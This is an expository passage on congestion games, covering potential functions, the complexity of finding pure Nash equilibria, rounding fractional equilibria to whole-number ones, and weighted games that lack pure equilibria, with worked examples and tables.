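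Ordinal and generalised ordinal potentials differ only in how they treat moves that leave a player's cost unchanged. Suppose that, in the chase between a pursuer and an evader on two roads, the evader minds capture only on the lower road. If both are on the lower road, she moves up and the pursuer follows. This is an equilibrium, because she now gains nothing by moving. If she moved back down anyway, her cost would stay the same, and the pursuer would follow, returning both to where they started. An ordinal potential would have to fall at three of these four moves and stay constant at the fourth, which is impossible because it must return to its initial value. A generalised ordinal potential may rise at the move that leaves her cost unchanged, and this game has one.

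Any finite game with the finite improvement property has a generalised ordinal potential. One such potential is the number of allocations that can be reached from a given allocation by improving moves. This number falls at every improving move, because every allocation reachable after the move was also reachable before it, and the new allocation itself is no longer counted, since improving moves never lead back to it. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, instead counts the allocations from which improving moves lead to the given one, a number that rises at every improving move. Conversely, a cycle of strictly improving moves rules out all four kinds of potential, because the function would have to fall at every step and still return to its starting value. The original chase contains such a cycle.

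### The four-move test

Monderer and Shapley also gave a test for an exact potential that doesn't require guessing the function. The test uses cycles in which two players each switch between two strategies while everyone else's strategy stays fixed. The first player switches, then the second, then the first switches back, then the second does. An exact potential exists if and only if, for every such cycle, the moving player's change in cost, summed over the four moves, is zero.

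The condition is necessary because the changes in any function sum to zero around a closed loop. It is sufficient because every closed loop of single-player moves breaks up into four-move cycles and loops in which only one player moves, and the cost changes around a one-player loop always sum to zero. The sum of the movers' cost changes between two allocations is then the same along every path, so we can set $P$ to zero at one allocation and define it everywhere else by adding up the changes along any path from there.

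Two drivers who start together on one of two identical roads, where each road's cost equals its load, pass the test. The first driver lowers her cost by 1 when she switches roads, and the second raises his by 1 when he follows. The same changes occur when she switches back and he follows again, so the four changes sum to zero. In the chase, every move lowers the mover's cost by 1, so the sum is −4. The test amounts to requiring symmetry between players, so that your move changes my saving from moving by as much as my move changes yours. It is the counterpart, for indivisible players, of the test for Beckmann's function when a road's cost also depends on traffic elsewhere. Unequal weights tend to break the symmetry, and Dupont and colleagues note that for weighted players only affine and exponential costs guarantee a potential.

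By Rosenthal's theorem, every congestion game has an exact potential. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that every finite game with an exact potential $P$ is equivalent to a congestion game. When player $i$ alone changes her strategy, her cost and $P$ change by the same amount, so their difference, $D_i$, depends only on the other players' strategies. Her cost is therefore $P(s) + D_i(s_{-i})$, and we can build a congestion game in which separate resources contribute the two terms.

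For the first part, create a resource for every allocation $t$, and let a player use it whenever she plays her own strategy from $t$. All $n$ players use it at once only when the allocation is $t$, so let it cost $P(t)$ at load $n$ and nothing at lower loads. For the second part, create a resource for each player $i$ and each combination $t_{-i}$ of the others' strategies. Player $i$ always uses it, and each other player uses it unless she plays her strategy from $t_{-i}$. Player $i$ is alone on it exactly when the others play $t_{-i}$, so let it cost $D_i(t_{-i})$ at load 1 and nothing at higher loads. With three players who have two strategies each, this takes 8 resources of the first kind and 12 of the second.

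The costs in this construction jump between zero and arbitrary numbers, so it matters that Rosenthal's argument works for costs of any shape. Fabrikant and colleagues call the equivalence disappointing because it means exact potentials prove the existence of pure equilibria for essentially no games beyond Rosenthal's.

### Equilibria without a potential

A game can have a pure equilibrium without having a potential of any kind. Milchtaich studied singleton games in which each player has her own cost function for each resource, and no cost falls as the load rises. He meant the model to apply to animals as well as traffic. Milinsky had fed six sticklebacks from both ends of a tank and found that they divided themselves, on average, in proportion to the food supply. Milchtaich asked whether a stable division must exist if the fish prefer different foods.

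Picking the lowest entries from one list of costs no longer works, because each player has a different list. Improving moves can also cycle. Suppose Ann and Ben choose among three roads. Road 1 costs Ann 0 if she is alone and 3 if she shares it, while road 2 always costs her 1 and road 3 always costs her 2. Ben's costs are the same with roads 1 and 2 exchanged.

| Ann's road | Ben's road | Next move | Mover's cost |
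|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Ann to road 2 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Ben to road 3 | 3 to 2 |
| 2 | 3 | Ann to road 1 | 1 to 0 |
| 1 | 3 | Ben to road 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Ann to road 3 | 3 to 2 |
| 3 | 1 | Ben to road 2 | 1 to 0 |

The last move returns the players to the first row, so the game has no potential. It still has two pure equilibria. In one, Ann takes road 1 and Ben takes road 2, and each has cost 0. In the other, they swap roads and each has cost 1.

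Ann and Ben could have avoided the cycle by always moving to the best road for them, but with three players even that can fail. In Milchtaich's example, each player finds one of three roads unacceptable. Of the other two, she prefers her favourite if either would be hers alone, but the other one if she has to share. From a suitable start, players who take strict turns and always choose their best reply return to where they began after six moves. With only two roads, cycles can't occur. In any cycle, some player would have to join a road just as its load reached its highest level. The other road would never be emptier than at that moment, and hers would never be fuller, so she would never want to go back, as she must for the cycle to close.

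Milchtaich proves that an equilibrium always exists by adding players one at a time. Suppose that all players except one newcomer are in equilibrium. The newcomer takes the road that is best for her, which adds one user to it. Only players on that road can now gain by leaving. If one of them moves to the road that is best for her, the first road returns to its original load and the second has the extra user. At every stage, exactly one road is one user above its original load.

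When a player moves, the road she chooses has the extra user and every other road is at its settled load. After any later moves, her road costs no more than when she chose it and the others cost no less, so she never moves again. The chain must therefore stop, and it stops only when nobody on the road with the extra user wants to leave. Players elsewhere who never moved face the same cost as before on their own road and at least the same costs on the others, so they stay too. Building up from one player to $n$ takes at most $n(n+1)/2$ steps, including the arrivals.

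Milchtaich shows that when all players are present from the start, some sequence of best replies leads from any allocation to an equilibrium. If players who want to move do so in a random order, they reach an equilibrium with probability one. According to *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (2024), the result extends beyond single resources to strategies that form the bases of a matroid, such as the spanning trees of a network. With strategies of this kind, a player who isn't at her best strategy can always improve by exchanging a single resource. Fabrikant and colleagues report that in general networks, games with player-specific delays can fail to have a pure equilibrium.

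The proof also depends on equal weights. If a player of weight 3 arrives on a road and drives away a player of weight 1, the road is still 2 above its settled load, so several roads can be overloaded at once. A player's choice then needn't remain her best. Milchtaich gives a game with weights 1, 2 and 3 that has no pure equilibrium. A simplified version keeps each player's best replies. All three players may use a main road, which costs everyone the total weight on it, and each has one alternative:

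- The player of weight 3 has a private road that always costs 4.5.
- The player of weight 1 has a lane that always costs her 3.5.
- The player of weight 2 may use the same lane, which costs her 2.5 if she is alone and 5.5 if she shares it.

The heaviest player takes the main road exactly when the middle player doesn't, because the road's load is at most 4 without the middle player and at least 5 with them. The lightest takes it exactly when the heaviest doesn't, because the load is at most 3 without the heaviest and at least 4 with them. The middle player takes it exactly when the lightest doesn't, because the lane costs 5.5 when the lightest is in it. So in every pair of players, one wants to avoid the other's route. Two of the three must share a route, so there is no pure equilibrium. The example needs both unequal weights and personal cost functions. Milchtaich shows that in singleton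 games with rising costs, improving moves always end if the players differ in weight but share the same cost functions.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Even when improving moves must end, they may take a very long time, but in singleton games with shared cost functions they end within $n^2 m$ moves for $n$ players and $m$ resources. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, credit this bound to Ieong and colleagues. The proof replaces every cost with its rank among the $nm$ possible costs. A move that lowers a player's cost also lowers the rank of that cost, so it lowers the potential computed from ranks by at least 1. That potential is a sum of $n$ ranks, none above $nm$, so it starts no higher than $n^2 m$. Thirty drivers on two roads therefore settle within 1,800 moves, although they have over a billion possible allocations.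 Ackermann and colleagues prove a similar bound for best replies in matroid games. They also show that no wider condition on the individual players' strategy sets guarantees fast convergence.

For congestion games in general, the relevant measure of difficulty is the class PLS (polynomial local search). A problem in PLS asks for a solution with no better neighbouring solution. We must be able to find a starting solution, compute a solution's value, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none, each in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if we can translate every other problem in the class into it, and translate its solutions back, in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one PLS-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in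 PLS.

Rosenthal's potential places the search for a pure equilibrium in PLS. The solutions are allocations, and two allocations are neighbours if they differ by one player's move. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that the search is PLS-complete. Their simplest proof starts from a problem with true-or-false variables and weighted clauses of three variables each, where a clause fails if all three variables have the same value. The task is to find an assignment in which changing any single variable would not reduce the total weight of failed clauses.

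The puzzle becomes a game in which each variable is a player and each clause has two resources, one for "true" and one for "false". A player who chooses "true" uses the "true" resource of every clause she appears in, and likewise for "false". Each resource has cost zero with one or two users and cost equal to the clause's weight with three. $P$ then equals the total weight of failed clauses, so the pure equilibria are the solutions of the puzzle. The same proof yields games with starting allocations from which every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long.

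An equilibrium is easier to find when costs rise with congestion and all players travel between the same two points of a network. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each road with $n$ parallel lanes that hold one player each and cost $c(1), c(2), \dots, c(n)$. A minimum-cost flow of $n$ players fills the lowest-cost lanes first, so its total cost is $P$, and standard algorithms find this equilibrium in polynomial time. Players who improve one at a time may take much longer to reach an equilibrium. Ackermann and colleagues show that in some of these games every sequence of best replies from certain starting points is exponentially long.

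Allowing slightly unstable allocations doesn't make them easier to find in general. Skopalik and Vöcking proved in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* that, for any fixed $\alpha > 1$, it is PLS-complete to find an allocation in which no player can cut her cost by a factor of $\alpha$. The problem becomes easier when the costs are restricted. For linear costs, *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) cites a polynomial-time algorithm by Caragiannis and colleagues that achieves a factor just above 2.

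Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, and there may be many more mixed ones, so finding a mixed equilibrium is no harder than finding a pure one. Rosenthal's potential and Nash's fixed-point theorem each guarantee that a congestion game has a mixed equilibrium, so the problem of finding one lies in both PLS and PPAD, a class of search problems that includes finding Brouwer fixed points. The intersection of the two classes is called CLS, for continuous local search. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, proved that finding any Nash equilibrium of a network congestion game is CLS-complete, even if every road's cost is a fixed multiple of its load. Babichenko and Rubinstein had already proved this for congestion games whose strategies need not be paths in a common network.

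The new proof starts from a CLS-complete problem about quadratic functions on a cube, whose solutions may all be fractional. The game that encodes the problem always has a pure equilibrium, in which every probability is 0 or 1, so these probabilities can't directly represent a fractional solution. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore build a potential with a set of control variables. If a control variable is fractional at an equilibrium, the variables attached to it give a solution directly. If all the control variables are 0 or 1, together they encode a local minimum of the same problem on a fine grid, and rounding turns that into an exact solution.

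Letting players randomise therefore does not make an equilibrium easy to find, even with linear costs, unless every problem in CLS is easy. With a continuum of players, however, Fabrikant and colleagues show that if costs rise at a bounded rate, an approximate equilibrium can be found in polynomial time by minimising Beckmann's function closely enough.

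## When a fractional equilibrium can be rounded to a whole-number one

We can try to turn a fractional equilibrium into a pure one by rounding. We first find the equilibrium loads for a continuum of players, where a load can be any real number. Then we round each load to a neighbouring whole number, so that 7.5 becomes 7 or 8, and keep the total equal to the number of players. Finally, we check that no indivisible player would do better by moving, since the rounded loads are a pure equilibrium only if this holds.

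### Identical resources, and any two resources

Suppose $n$ players each choose one of $m$ resources with the same cost function $c$, which never falls as the load grows. An even split, with $n/m$ players on each resource, is a fractional equilibrium. If $n = qm + r$, where $q$ and $r$ are integers and $0 \le r < m$, this rounds to a whole-number equilibrium with $q+1$ players on each of $r$ resources and $q$ on each of the others. For example, thirty drivers on four roads go from 7.5 on each road to 8, 8, 7 and 7.

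A player on a resource with load $q+1$ has cost $c(q+1)$. If she moved to a resource with load $q$, its load would become $q+1$ and her cost would still be $c(q+1)$. If she moved to another resource with load $q+1$, her cost would be $c(q+2)$. A player on a resource with load $q$ has cost $c(q)$ and would have cost at least $c(q+1)$ anywhere else. No player gains by moving, so the rounded allocation is a pure equilibrium.

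The proof requires costs to rise as more players share a resource. Suppose two friends choose between two bars, and each bar costs 2 for one person alone but 1 per person for two people together. The even split puts one friend in each bar, which is not an equilibrium because either friend would pay less by joining the other.

With two resources, rounding works even if their cost functions differ. Suppose the fractional load on the first lies between $k$ and $k+1$, and both resources cost $C$ at the fractional equilibrium. If we round the first load down to $k$, players on the first resource pay at most $C$ and would pay at least $C$ on the second, so only players on the second might want to move. They do so only if the second resource costs more at load $n-k$ than the first does at load $k+1$. If we round up to $k+1$, only players on the first might want to move, and they do so only if the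 first resource costs more at load $k+1$ than the second does at load $n-k$. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one rounding is stable.

### Fifty-five players

This argument does not extend to many resources. Suppose 55 players choose among eleven resources, where the first costs $x$ at load $x$ and each of the other ten costs $100x$. In the fractional equilibrium, the first resource has a load of 50 and each of the others has a load of 0.5, so they all cost 50.

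The load of 50 is already whole. The other ten loads must each become 0 or 1 and still add up to 5, so every rounding puts one player on each of five costly resources. Each of these five players has a cost of 100 but would have a cost of only 51 on the first resource, so no rounding is an equilibrium.

The game does have a pure equilibrium, with all 55 players on the first resource. Each player has a cost of 55 there and would have a cost of 100 on any other resource. This equilibrium is unique because, by a rule of Sbabou and colleagues, equilibrium loads come from the $n$ smallest entries in the list of each resource's costs at every load. Here those entries are the numbers from 1 to 55, with no ties. The equilibrium load on the first resource is therefore 5 higher than the fractional load, so rounding the fractional load cannot produce it.

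The same failure occurs with small numbers. With three players and three roads whose costs at load $x$ are $x$, $4x$ and $4x$, the fractional equilibrium loads are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Rounding leaves one player alone on a road with cost 4, but her cost would be 3 if she joined the other two. In both games, half a player on a high-cost resource incurs half the cost that a whole player would.

### Minimising the right function

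The fractional equilibrium minimises Beckmann's integral, but whether a whole-number allocation is stable depends on Rosenthal's sum. The two functions rank the whole-number allocations of the 55-player game differently.

| Allocation | Load on first resource | Loads on the other ten | Beckmann's integral | Rosenthal's sum | Total cost to players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional equilibrium | 50 | 0.5 on each | 1,375 | not defined | 2,750 |
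| Rounded | 50 | 1 on each of five | 1,500 | 1,775 | 3,000 |
| Pure equilibrium | 55 | 0 on each | 1,512.5 | 1,540 | 3,025 |

Minimising Beckmann's integral over whole-number loads wouldn't help, because the minimum is the rounded allocation, which is unstable: five players would leave it. When costs are proportional to loads, the integral is exactly half the players' total cost, so its whole-number minimum is also the allocation with the lowest total cost.

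So we should minimise Rosenthal's sum over whole-number loads rather than round the real-number minimiser of the integral. This is easy when every player can use every resource and costs rise with load. Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games*, let the players arrive one at a time and pick the resource with the lowest cost given the players already there. Later arrivals give earlier players no reason to switch. A newcomer who joins your resource had the same options as you and found none with a lower cost, and one who goes elsewhere only raises the cost of the alternatives. In the 55-player game, every arrival picks the first resource.

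Real-number loads can still be useful if we replace each cost curve with a step function, chosen so that the areas under the steps add up to Rosenthal's sum at whole-number loads. A costly resource then costs 100 at any load above zero, and the continuum of players puts its whole load of 55 on the first resource. Beckmann's integral for these stepped costs is linear between consecutive whole-number loads. In games where each strategy is a single resource, the integral always has a minimum at whole-number loads, so no rounding is needed. If strategies are sets of resources, whether it has such a minimum depends on the constraints that the strategies put on the loads.

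### From loads back to strategies

Rosenthal's sum depends only on the loads, so we can try to find the loads that minimize it first and then assign strategies to players. *Totally Unimodular Congestion Games* (Del Pia, Ferris and Michini, 2018) takes this approach. It could fail if the minimum over real-number loads is fractional, or if the loads are whole numbers but no combination of strategies produces them.

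Del Pia and colleagues rule out both when all players have the same strategies and a totally unimodular matrix describes them. A matrix is totally unimodular if every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. If the constraints $Ax \ge b$ have such a matrix and $b$ consists of whole numbers, every corner of the region they define has whole-number coordinates. This is because each corner solves a square system of equations, and Cramer's rule gives each coordinate as a whole number divided by the system's determinant, which here is 1 or −1. If a linear function has a minimum on a region with corners, it attains that minimum at a corner, so linear programming, the standard method for minimising linear functions under linear constraints, can find a whole-number solution.

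A variant of their taxi example shows the procedure. Three drivers choose which of a day's four shifts to work, and no driver may skip two shifts in a row. When $k$ drivers work the same shift, each incurs a cost of $3k$ if it is shift 1 or 4, and $2k$ if it is shift 2 or 3. A driver who works no more than she must has three options: shifts 1 and 3, shifts 2 and 3, or shifts 2 and 4.

1. Write a strategy as a list of 0s and 1s, where $x_e = 1$ if the driver works shift $e$. The rule becomes $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, $x_2 + x_3 \ge 1$ and $x_3 + x_4 \ge 1$. The 1s in each row of this matrix are consecutive, and every matrix with this property is totally unimodular.

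2. Add up the constraints over all players. If $z_e$ is the load on shift $e$, then $z_1 + z_2 \ge 3$, $z_2 + z_3 \ge 3$ and $z_3 + z_4 \ge 3$, and no load exceeds 3. In general, $Az \ge nb$ with every load between 0 and $n$.

3. Make Rosenthal's sum linear. For each resource $e$ and each $k$ from 1 to $n$, let $y_e^k$ be 1 if at least $k$ players use $e$, and 0 otherwise. The load is $z_e = y_e^1 + \dots + y_e^n$, and the sum becomes
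$$\sum_e \sum_{k=1}^{n} c_e(k)\, y_e^k.$$
Because costs never fall, a minimum never needs to include the second place on a shift without the first.

4. Let each $y_e^k$ be any real number between 0 and 1, and solve the linear programme. Its matrix consists of $n$ copies of $A$ side by side. This is still totally unimodular, because a square block that contains the same column twice has determinant 0. The minimum is therefore at whole numbers. For the drivers, the loads are 1, 2, 2 and 1, and Rosenthal's sum is $3 + (2+4) + (2+4) + 3 = 18$.

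5. Take off one player's strategy at a time, so that the loads left over still satisfy the summed constraints for the remaining players. The fractional choice $z/n$ always does this. Since the conditions on the choice again have a totally unimodular matrix, some whole-number choice does it too. If the first driver works shifts 2 and 3, one unit of load remains on every shift. The second driver can take shifts 1 and 3, which leaves shifts 2 and 4 for the third.

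The first driver has a cost of 8 and the others have a cost of 7 each, while any driver who switched would have a cost of at least 10. The allocation is therefore a pure equilibrium, as any allocation that minimizes Rosenthal's sum must be.

In the continuum version, the loads are 1.2, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.2. Rounding them to 2, 1, 1 and 2 keeps the total but puts only two units on the middle shifts. The rule requires at least three there, so no choice of strategies produces these loads. Rounding each load separately can therefore fail when strategies contain more than one resource, because the rounded loads may not be feasible.

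The number of steps the procedure takes is polynomial in the number of players, resources and constraints. It covers network games where all players share the same origin and destination, for which it reproduces the minimum-cost flow method of Fabrikant and colleagues. It also covers games where each player chooses a matching, an edge cover, a vertex cover or a stable set in the same bipartite graph. Del Pia and colleagues illustrate vertex covers with advertisers who place posters at junctions in a road network. Each advertiser wants every traveller to pass one of its posters, and posters at a junction compete for attention.

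### Which loads can be split

Total unimodularity is sufficient for the last step of the procedure but not necessary. Kleer and Schäfer (2020), in *Computation and efficiency of potential function minimizers of combinatorial congestion games*, identify the condition this step requires. They describe each player's strategies by constraints $Ax \le b_i$, where $A$ is the same for every player but $b_i$ may differ. Summing over players gives a region of loads $y$ with $Ay \le \sum_i b_i$. The region has the integer decomposition property if every whole-number point in it is a sum of whole-number points, one from each player's region. When it has this property, its whole-number points are exactly the loads that some choice of strategies produces.

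The property can fail even if all players have the same options and every corner of each player's region has whole-number coordinates. Suppose two players may each rent any two of three machines, or none. The summed constraints allow a load of 1 on each machine, because assigning half a player to each of the three pairs produces that load and uses only one and a half players. But two whole players always rent an even number of machines in total, so they can't produce a total load of 3.

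It can also fail when players have different destinations. Say Ann must drive from $A$ to $A'$ and Ben from $B$ to $B'$, and a direct road joins each origin to each destination. The summed constraints require only that one car leave each origin and one reach each destination. If the roads from $A$ to $B'$ and from $B$ to $A'$ are the fastest, the best loads put one car on each of these, and each driver reaches the other's destination. Kleer and Schäfer identify this as the obstacle in network games without a common origin. These games still have a pure equilibrium, by Rosenthal's theorem, but finding one is PLS-complete. Del Pia and colleagues prove the same for matchings and covers when players have different subgraphs, even if costs are linear.

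The integer decomposition property alone doesn't ensure that the linear programme has a whole-number solution. Kleer and Schäfer add a condition called box-total dual integrality, which means that if we restrict the region to loads between any whole-number bounds, every corner still has whole-number coordinates. This condition is more general than total unimodularity. If both properties hold and we can efficiently test whether loads satisfy the constraints, the first four steps of the procedure run in polynomial time.

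The integer decomposition property guarantees that the split in the fifth step exists, but Kleer and Schäfer know of no general method that finds it quickly, so each class of games needs its own. When players have the same strategies, a stronger property is enough to find the split. It requires that the region of choices for one player's part that leave the rest feasible for the others has corners with whole-number coordinates. We can then remove one player's strategy at a time, as with the taxi drivers.

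The equilibria this method finds are also fairly efficient. For affine costs (a constant plus a multiple of the load), Kleer and Schäfer show that the total cost is at most $4/3$ of the lowest possible total, the same bound as for a continuum of drivers. In the 55-player game, the ratio is 3,025 to 3,000.

### Matroids

Loads split especially easily when each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (Takazawa, 2024) defines bases by an exchange rule. For any two bases $S$ and $S'$, we can replace any element of $S$ that isn't in $S'$ with some element of $S'$ that isn't in $S$ and get another base. This rule implies that all bases have the same size. The spanning trees of a graph satisfy it, and so do the three-item subsets of a list of ten items.

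Players may have different matroids here, unlike in the symmetric games above. For any group $U$ of resources, let $r_i(U)$ be the largest number of resources from $U$ that a single strategy of player $i$ can include. The load on $U$ can't exceed the sum of $r_i(U)$ over all players. For matroids, whole-number loads that satisfy this limit for every $U$ and have the right total can always be split into one strategy per player, and Del Pia and colleagues cite polynomial-time methods for finding the split.

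A greedy algorithm finds the best loads. It adds one unit of load at a time to the resource where the next unit has the lowest cost, skipping any resource where that unit would break a limit. Suppose Ann and Ben can use roads 1 and 2, but Cat can use only road 2. Each player's cost is the load on road 1 and five times the load on road 2. The first two units go to road 1, at costs of 1 and 2. A third unit there would have a cost of 3, but only Ann and Ben can use road 1, so the last unit goes to road 2 at a cost of 5. When every player can use every road, the algorithm takes the smallest entries from the list of costs.

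### When the minimum is hard to find

Without such structure, Rosenthal's sum still has a minimum, but it may be hard to compute. Bilò and colleagues classify games with rising costs by the largest number of resources in a strategy. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

| Largest strategy | Same strategies for everyone | Strategies may differ |
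|---|---|---|
| 1 resource | polynomial | polynomial |
| 2 resources | polynomial | NP-hard |
| 3 or more resources | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The hard cases remain hard with linear costs. When each strategy is a pair of resources, the polynomial method replaces each resource with $n$ one-player copies, with costs set as for the lanes in the network method of Fabrikant and colleagues. Each player links a copy of one resource to a copy of another. The task is then to choose $n$ links with the lowest total cost and no copy in common, which is a standard matching problem. With strategies of three resources, the method would have to find the best matching of triples, which is NP-hard.

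The classification gives the difficulty of the hardest games of each size, so particular games may be easier. For example, a route through a city may include hundreds of roads, but the minimum is easy to find when all drivers share an origin and a destination, because the network constraints are totally unimodular. Even when the minimum is hard to find, a pure equilibrium may be easier to find because it need only be a local minimum. Bilò and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a pure equilibrium in games with rising costs where each strategy uses two resources, or three if all players share the same strategies.

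They also give a polynomial-time method that, for linear costs, finds an allocation whose Rosenthal sum is at most about 1.5 times the minimum. This allocation may not be an equilibrium, but if the players then make improving moves, they reach one where the sum is no higher.

The linear programme can fail when costs fall as the load rises. On the ferry that costs 12 to hire, the first three places cost 12, 6 and 4, and the programme would select the third without the first two. If all players have the same strategies and every cost falls as the load rises, a minimum is still easy to find, because at least one minimum has everyone using the same strategy. Bilò and colleagues show that finding a minimum becomes NP-hard when players' options differ, even if each player chooses between only two single resources and all resources have the same cost function.

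### A lottery over rounded assignments

All these methods need a potential function. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2024), in *Fair Congested Assignment Problem*, use rounding without one. They assign $n$ people to posts, such as offices or school classes, where each person has her own preferences over posts and crowding but always prefers a given post to be less crowded. An assignment is competitive if nobody would prefer another occupied post at its current load, or being alone at an empty one. This condition is stricter than pure equilibrium because it ignores the crowding a person would add by moving, so every competitive assignment is a pure equilibrium.

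A competitive assignment of whole people may not exist, but competitive fractional loads always do, by Kakutani's theorem. At these loads, we can divide each person among her favourite posts so that the shares at each post add up to its load. The loads are also unique, except possibly at posts where they are at most 1. Suppose there were two sets of competitive loads, and take the posts that are fuller in the second. Anyone who chooses one of these posts under the second set would choose only from this group under the first, because these posts are then emptier and all others are at least as full. The first set would therefore put at least as many people in the group as the second, which contradicts the group being fuller in the second.

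Bogomolnaia and Moulin turn the fractional loads into a lottery over assignments of whole people. In each assignment, everyone is at one of her favourite posts and every load is the competitive load rounded up or down. The average loads over the lottery equal the competitive loads. The proof treats each person's probability of getting each post as a variable and looks at the corners of the region of permitted probabilities. If a corner had fractional probabilities, we could follow a chain of them from person to post to person, alternately raising and lowering them slightly. We could also make the reverse change, so the point would lie midway between two other permitted points and couldn't be a corner. Each corner is therefore an assignment of whole people, and the competitive loads are a weighted average of the loads at the corners.

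In one of their examples, twelve people of two types choose among three posts. Translated into costs, a left-type person's cost is the load at the left post, the load plus 2 at the middle post, and the load plus 4 at the right post. For the right type, the costs of the left and right posts are swapped. The competitive loads are $4\tfrac23$, $2\tfrac23$ and $4\tfrac23$, and the lottery gives equal chances to the loads (5, 2, 5), (5, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 5). All three assignments are pure equilibria, but none is competitive. With loads of (5, 2, 5), people at the left post have a cost of 5 and envy the left-type person in the middle, whose cost is 4. Anyone who moved to the middle post would raise its load to 3 and still have a cost of 5.

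Rounding doesn't always give a pure equilibrium in this model, although Milchtaich's theorem guarantees that one exists. It does in the 55-player game, because Bogomolnaia and Moulin treat any load below 1 as a load of 1, so each of the other ten resources has a cost of 100 even at a fractional load. But if we increase the number of players to 165, the competitive loads are 150 on the first resource and 1.5 on each of the other ten. Every rounding then puts two players together on one of those ten at a cost of 200 each, and either could move to the first resource at a cost of only 151. The only pure equilibrium has a load of 155 on the first resource and 1 on each of the others. Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that every rounded assignment is approximately competitive, with an error that depends on how much harm one extra player on a resource can cause.

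Fewer of these results hold when people add different weights to the load. Competitive fractional loads still exist, and a lottery over whole assignments still produces them on average, with everyone at a post that she favours at those loads. The competitive loads need not be unique, but at most one set of them can have every post in use carrying more than the weight of any person who favours it. Each assignment's loads are no longer guaranteed to be close to the competitive ones, so the assignments are no longer guaranteed to be approximately competitive.

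Bogomolnaia and Moulin give an example with two people of weight 10, one of weight 1 and two posts, where the competitive loads are 11 and 10. In one of their lotteries, the light person is always at the second post, so the load at the first can only be 0, 10 or 20. For that load to average 11, both heavy people must be at the first post at least a tenth of the time, and the loads are then 20 and 1.

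## Players of unequal size and costs shared in proportion to size

Unequal weights make rounding less accurate, and they can also leave a game with no pure equilibrium, even when everyone faces the same cost function on each resource. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the cost functions, the rule that divides costs among users, and the players' available strategies.

### A common price per unit of weight

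In a weighted congestion game, player $i$ has a weight $w_i > 0$, and the load $x_e$ on a resource is the total weight of its users. Harks and Klimm (2012), in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, define her cost as

$$w_i \sum_{e \in s_i} c_e(x_e).$$

Every user of resource $e$ has the same cost per unit of weight, $c_e(x_e)$. A player's unit cost is the sum of these costs over the resources she uses, and her total cost is her weight times her unit cost. Since her weight is fixed, her best strategy is the one with the lowest unit cost.

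The same formula describes players who share a bill. Suppose the users of a resource have a joint cost of $x_e c_e(x_e)$. Under proportional cost sharing, player $i$ pays the fraction $w_i/x_e$ of it, which is $w_i c_e(x_e)$. If lorries of 10 and 30 tonnes share a ferry that costs 120 to hire, the price is 3 per tonne and they pay 30 and 90. A fixed bill of $\gamma$ corresponds to $c_e(x) = \gamma/x$, so a third lorry would lower the price per tonne. According to Kollias and Roughgarden's *Restoring Pure Equilibria to Weighted Congestion Games*, almost all research on weighted players uses this rule.

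Weights add little difficulty when players can split. Harks points out that a weighted splittable game becomes an unweighted one if each player's allocation is measured in units of weight. This change of units doesn't work for indivisible players, because a player of weight 2 can't behave like two players of weight 1.

### Two players with no stable allocation

Player 1 has weight 1 and chooses $\{a\}$ or $\{b,c\}$. Player 2 has weight 2 and chooses $\{b\}$ or $\{a,c\}$. The prices are as follows.

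| Resource | Load 1 | Load 2 | Load 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| $b$ | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 10 |

There are four allocations, and each has an improving move.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's unit cost | Player 2's unit cost | Improving move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a\}$ | $\{b\}$ | 20 | 25 | Player 2 to $\{a,c\}$: 25 to 20 |
| $\{a\}$ | $\{a,c\}$ | 20 | 20 + 0 = 20 | Player 1 to $\{b,c\}$: 20 to 15 |
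| $\{b,c\}$ | $\{a,c\}$ | 5 + 10 = 15 | 20 + 10 = 30 | Player 2 to $\{b\}$: 30 to 25 |
| $\{b,c\}$ | $\{b\}$ | 25 + 0 = 25 | 25 | Player 1 to $\{a\}$: 25 to 20 |

Each move leads to the next row, and the last move leads back to the first row, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Every move lowers the mover's cost by 5 per unit of weight. The cycle is again a chase between a pursuer and an evader, with player 2 as the pursuer.

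The players have opposite interests because of their weights. Resource $b$ has cost 25 whenever player 2 uses it, so she loses nothing if player 1 joins her there. Player 1 prefers to use $b$ alone, because its cost is then only 5. Resource $c$ has cost 0 unless both players use it. Its cost is then 10, and player 2 switches back to $b$. If both players had the same weight, Rosenthal's theorem would guarantee an equilibrium.

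According to Milchtaich's *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games* (2015), Libman and Orda (2001) gave the first example of a two-player weighted network game with no pure equilibrium. In Milchtaich's own version, players with weights 1 and 2 travel between the same two points, and one road has a cost of $\alpha x^2$ at load $x$. The game has exactly one pure equilibrium at $\alpha = 10/9$, but a small increase to $\alpha = 9/8$ leaves it with none. Player 2 is indifferent between two routes in that equilibrium, so a slightly higher cost on this road makes her switch.

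Now suppose the weight in the first game can be divided into tiny parts, as in a continuum, and prices are interpolated linearly between whole-number loads, with $c$ free up to a load of 2. If all of player 1's weight is on $\{a\}$, and player 2 has 1.75 on $\{b\}$ and 0.25 on $\{a,c\}$, the loads on $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1.25, 1.75 and 0.25. The price of $a$ is 20, the price of $b$ is $5 + 0.75 \times 20 = 20$, and $c$ is free. All four strategies have a unit cost of 20, so no part of the weight gains by moving.

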